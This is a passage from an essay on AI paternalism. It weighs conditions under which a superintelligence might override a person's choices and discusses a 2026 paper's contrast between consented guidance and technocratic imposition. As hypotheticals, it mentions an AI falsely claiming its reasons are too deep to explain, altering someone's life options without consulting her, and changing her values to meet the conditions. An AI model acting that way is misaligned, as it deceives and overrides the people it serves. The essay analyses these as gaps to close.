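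A superintelligence could usually just explain its reasons, as at Mill's bridge, so it would seldom meet the third requirement outside emergencies. The exception is when people can't understand the relevant fact, and an AI could abuse that exception by claiming that its reasons were always too deep to explain. London and Heidari also suggest that society may reasonably prohibit very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the case meets these requirements. The case of a climber like Ines, who knows the risks, seems unlikely to meet them.

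The two conditions leave two gaps. First, they compare the lives available before and after a change, regardless of who made it. An AI could meet both conditions and still swap one of Ines's best lives for another that was better by her own standards, without consulting her. It would be acting like Enoch's daughter with the salt. Second, the model treats a person's values as fixed, so anyone applying it to Marta must specify that the sculptor's values count. Otherwise the AI could meet the conditions by changing her values first. The conditions are only necessary, and adding a requirement of actual consent would fill both gaps.

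### Care and paternalism in today's assistants

AI developers face a much smaller version of this problem. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They recognise that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden beliefs about values, pushes users towards a narrow set of values and defends this as benevolent. They also warn against treating wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise.

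Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. An assistant that keeps reminding a man to stop reading the news at midnight is guiding him if he asked it to, but imposing on him if its developer decided that everybody should sleep more. They add that some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, and that others should be able to choose one that holds them to their long-term aims.

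This leaves open what the assistant should do on Leo's twelfth day, when a user who asked for guidance tells it to stop. It also leaves open what should happen when a community's goals conflict with a member's, because Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to decide what a system pursues. If Ruth's parish set up an assistant that discouraged its members from reading atheists, her neighbours, instead of a company, would be imposing their goals on her. She could switch to another assistant. Under a single superintelligence there might be no other, so it would have to let her change its settings herself.
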